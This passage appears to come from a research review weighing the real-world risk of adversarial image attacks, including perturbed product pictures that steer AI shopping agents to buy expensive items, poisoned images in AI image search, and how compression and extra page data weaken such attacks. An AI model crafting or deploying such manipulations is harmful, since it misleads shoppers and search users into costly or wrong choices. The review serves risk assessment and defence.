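Qian and Kang (2026) acknowledge such a gap in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*. They perturbed a product's image so that shopping agents told to buy the cheapest item would choose an expensive one. Each of their 200 test pages showed one expensive and one cheap product in the style of Amazon, eBay or Taobao. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, one agent chose the expensive product on 82% of the pages, compared with 4% without the attack. JPEG compression at quality 50 lowered this only to 72%, so the attack appears to survive compression well.

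Qian and Kang's attacker is a merchant who controls one product picture, but the optimisation also uses a screenshot of the finished page, or a page layout stable enough to predict where the product will appear. They say this makes their setting "stronger than pure offline merchant upload". They uploaded nothing to real platforms and don't present their work as a claim about live shops.

The difference affects both survival and ranking. The attack places its perturbation directly in the screenshot the agent receives. A merchant would have to upload a file, which the shop might shrink and recompress before displaying it. The merchant also can't choose the neighbouring products, and their own product must first appear on the page. The 72% therefore measures how well the perturbation withstands compression once the attacker has overcome these obstacles.

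Giving the agent other information can also weaken the attack. In a preliminary test by Qian and Kang, the attack's success rate fell from 82% to 52% when the agent could read the page's structure as well as the screenshot. The rate was between 35% and 41% on three commercial models that the attacker had no access to. In that test, the models chose once from a screenshot and did not complete a purchase.

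A similar problem affects attacks that learn from a system's responses. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that published studies report success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. It finds the attacks less effective against real cloud services and attributes the difference to common mistakes in how researchers test them.

### Whether anyone does this

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers mostly use simple tactics and that security teams therefore have little reason to prioritise defences against adversarial images. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and misuse, and found no incident that came from adversarial examples or used gradients.

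Apruzzese and colleagues also examined data from a security company whose detector uses deep learning to recognise fraudulent websites. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data. Among a small number of the others, they found tricks that people have known for decades. In a 2021 contest to evade such a detector, the first- and third-placed teams relied on their knowledge of the subject and needed only 320 and 608 queries.

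The effort required helps explain this preference. Computing time would hardly stop anyone from attacking image search, since Qian and Kang needed only about 45 seconds per picture on one data-centre graphics card. But an attacker still has to work out the likely encoder and processing, and may wait days to learn whether a planted image worked, while writing a misleading caption takes a minute. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, none counted human effort and only three gave a cost in money.

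The evidence comes mostly from spam and phishing, and Apruzzese and colleagues say they can't yet prove the claim in their title. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats their point for network intrusion detection systems, where attackers can't normally see the model. Image search is more exposed in this respect because some systems run public encoders.

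*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues that an attacker can try random changes and keep the best one without computing gradients, so a test can use a gradient attack in place of that slower search. This argument is weaker for planted images. Even after 100,000 queries each, the hubs that Zhang, Suya and colleagues refined by random search came first for at most 5% of captions on average.

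Published research on image search appears to document no malicious use of a perturbed image against a live engine. The successful attacks on Bing, Google and other services were tests by researchers. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) treats such tests as a separate category because they show that an attack is possible but not who would want to carry it out.

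The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried. A user who sees an irrelevant picture in the results is likely to blame the search engine and move on. If only 1% of attacks became known, there would be a 37% chance of hearing about none of the first 100. Researchers have documented other kinds of search manipulation, though. *GEOHunter* (2026) maps a real network for generative engine optimisation, the practice of shaping web content so that AI search tools favour it. It cites a study of search-engine poisoning that ran for nearly four years.

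Apruzzese and colleagues also see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. Ordinary compression and resizing are defences of this kind, and a search engine that already processes its images gets them without adding anything. They would protect it less if there were easy-to-use tools for making attacks that survive processing, since an attacker could then account for the processing without understanding it.
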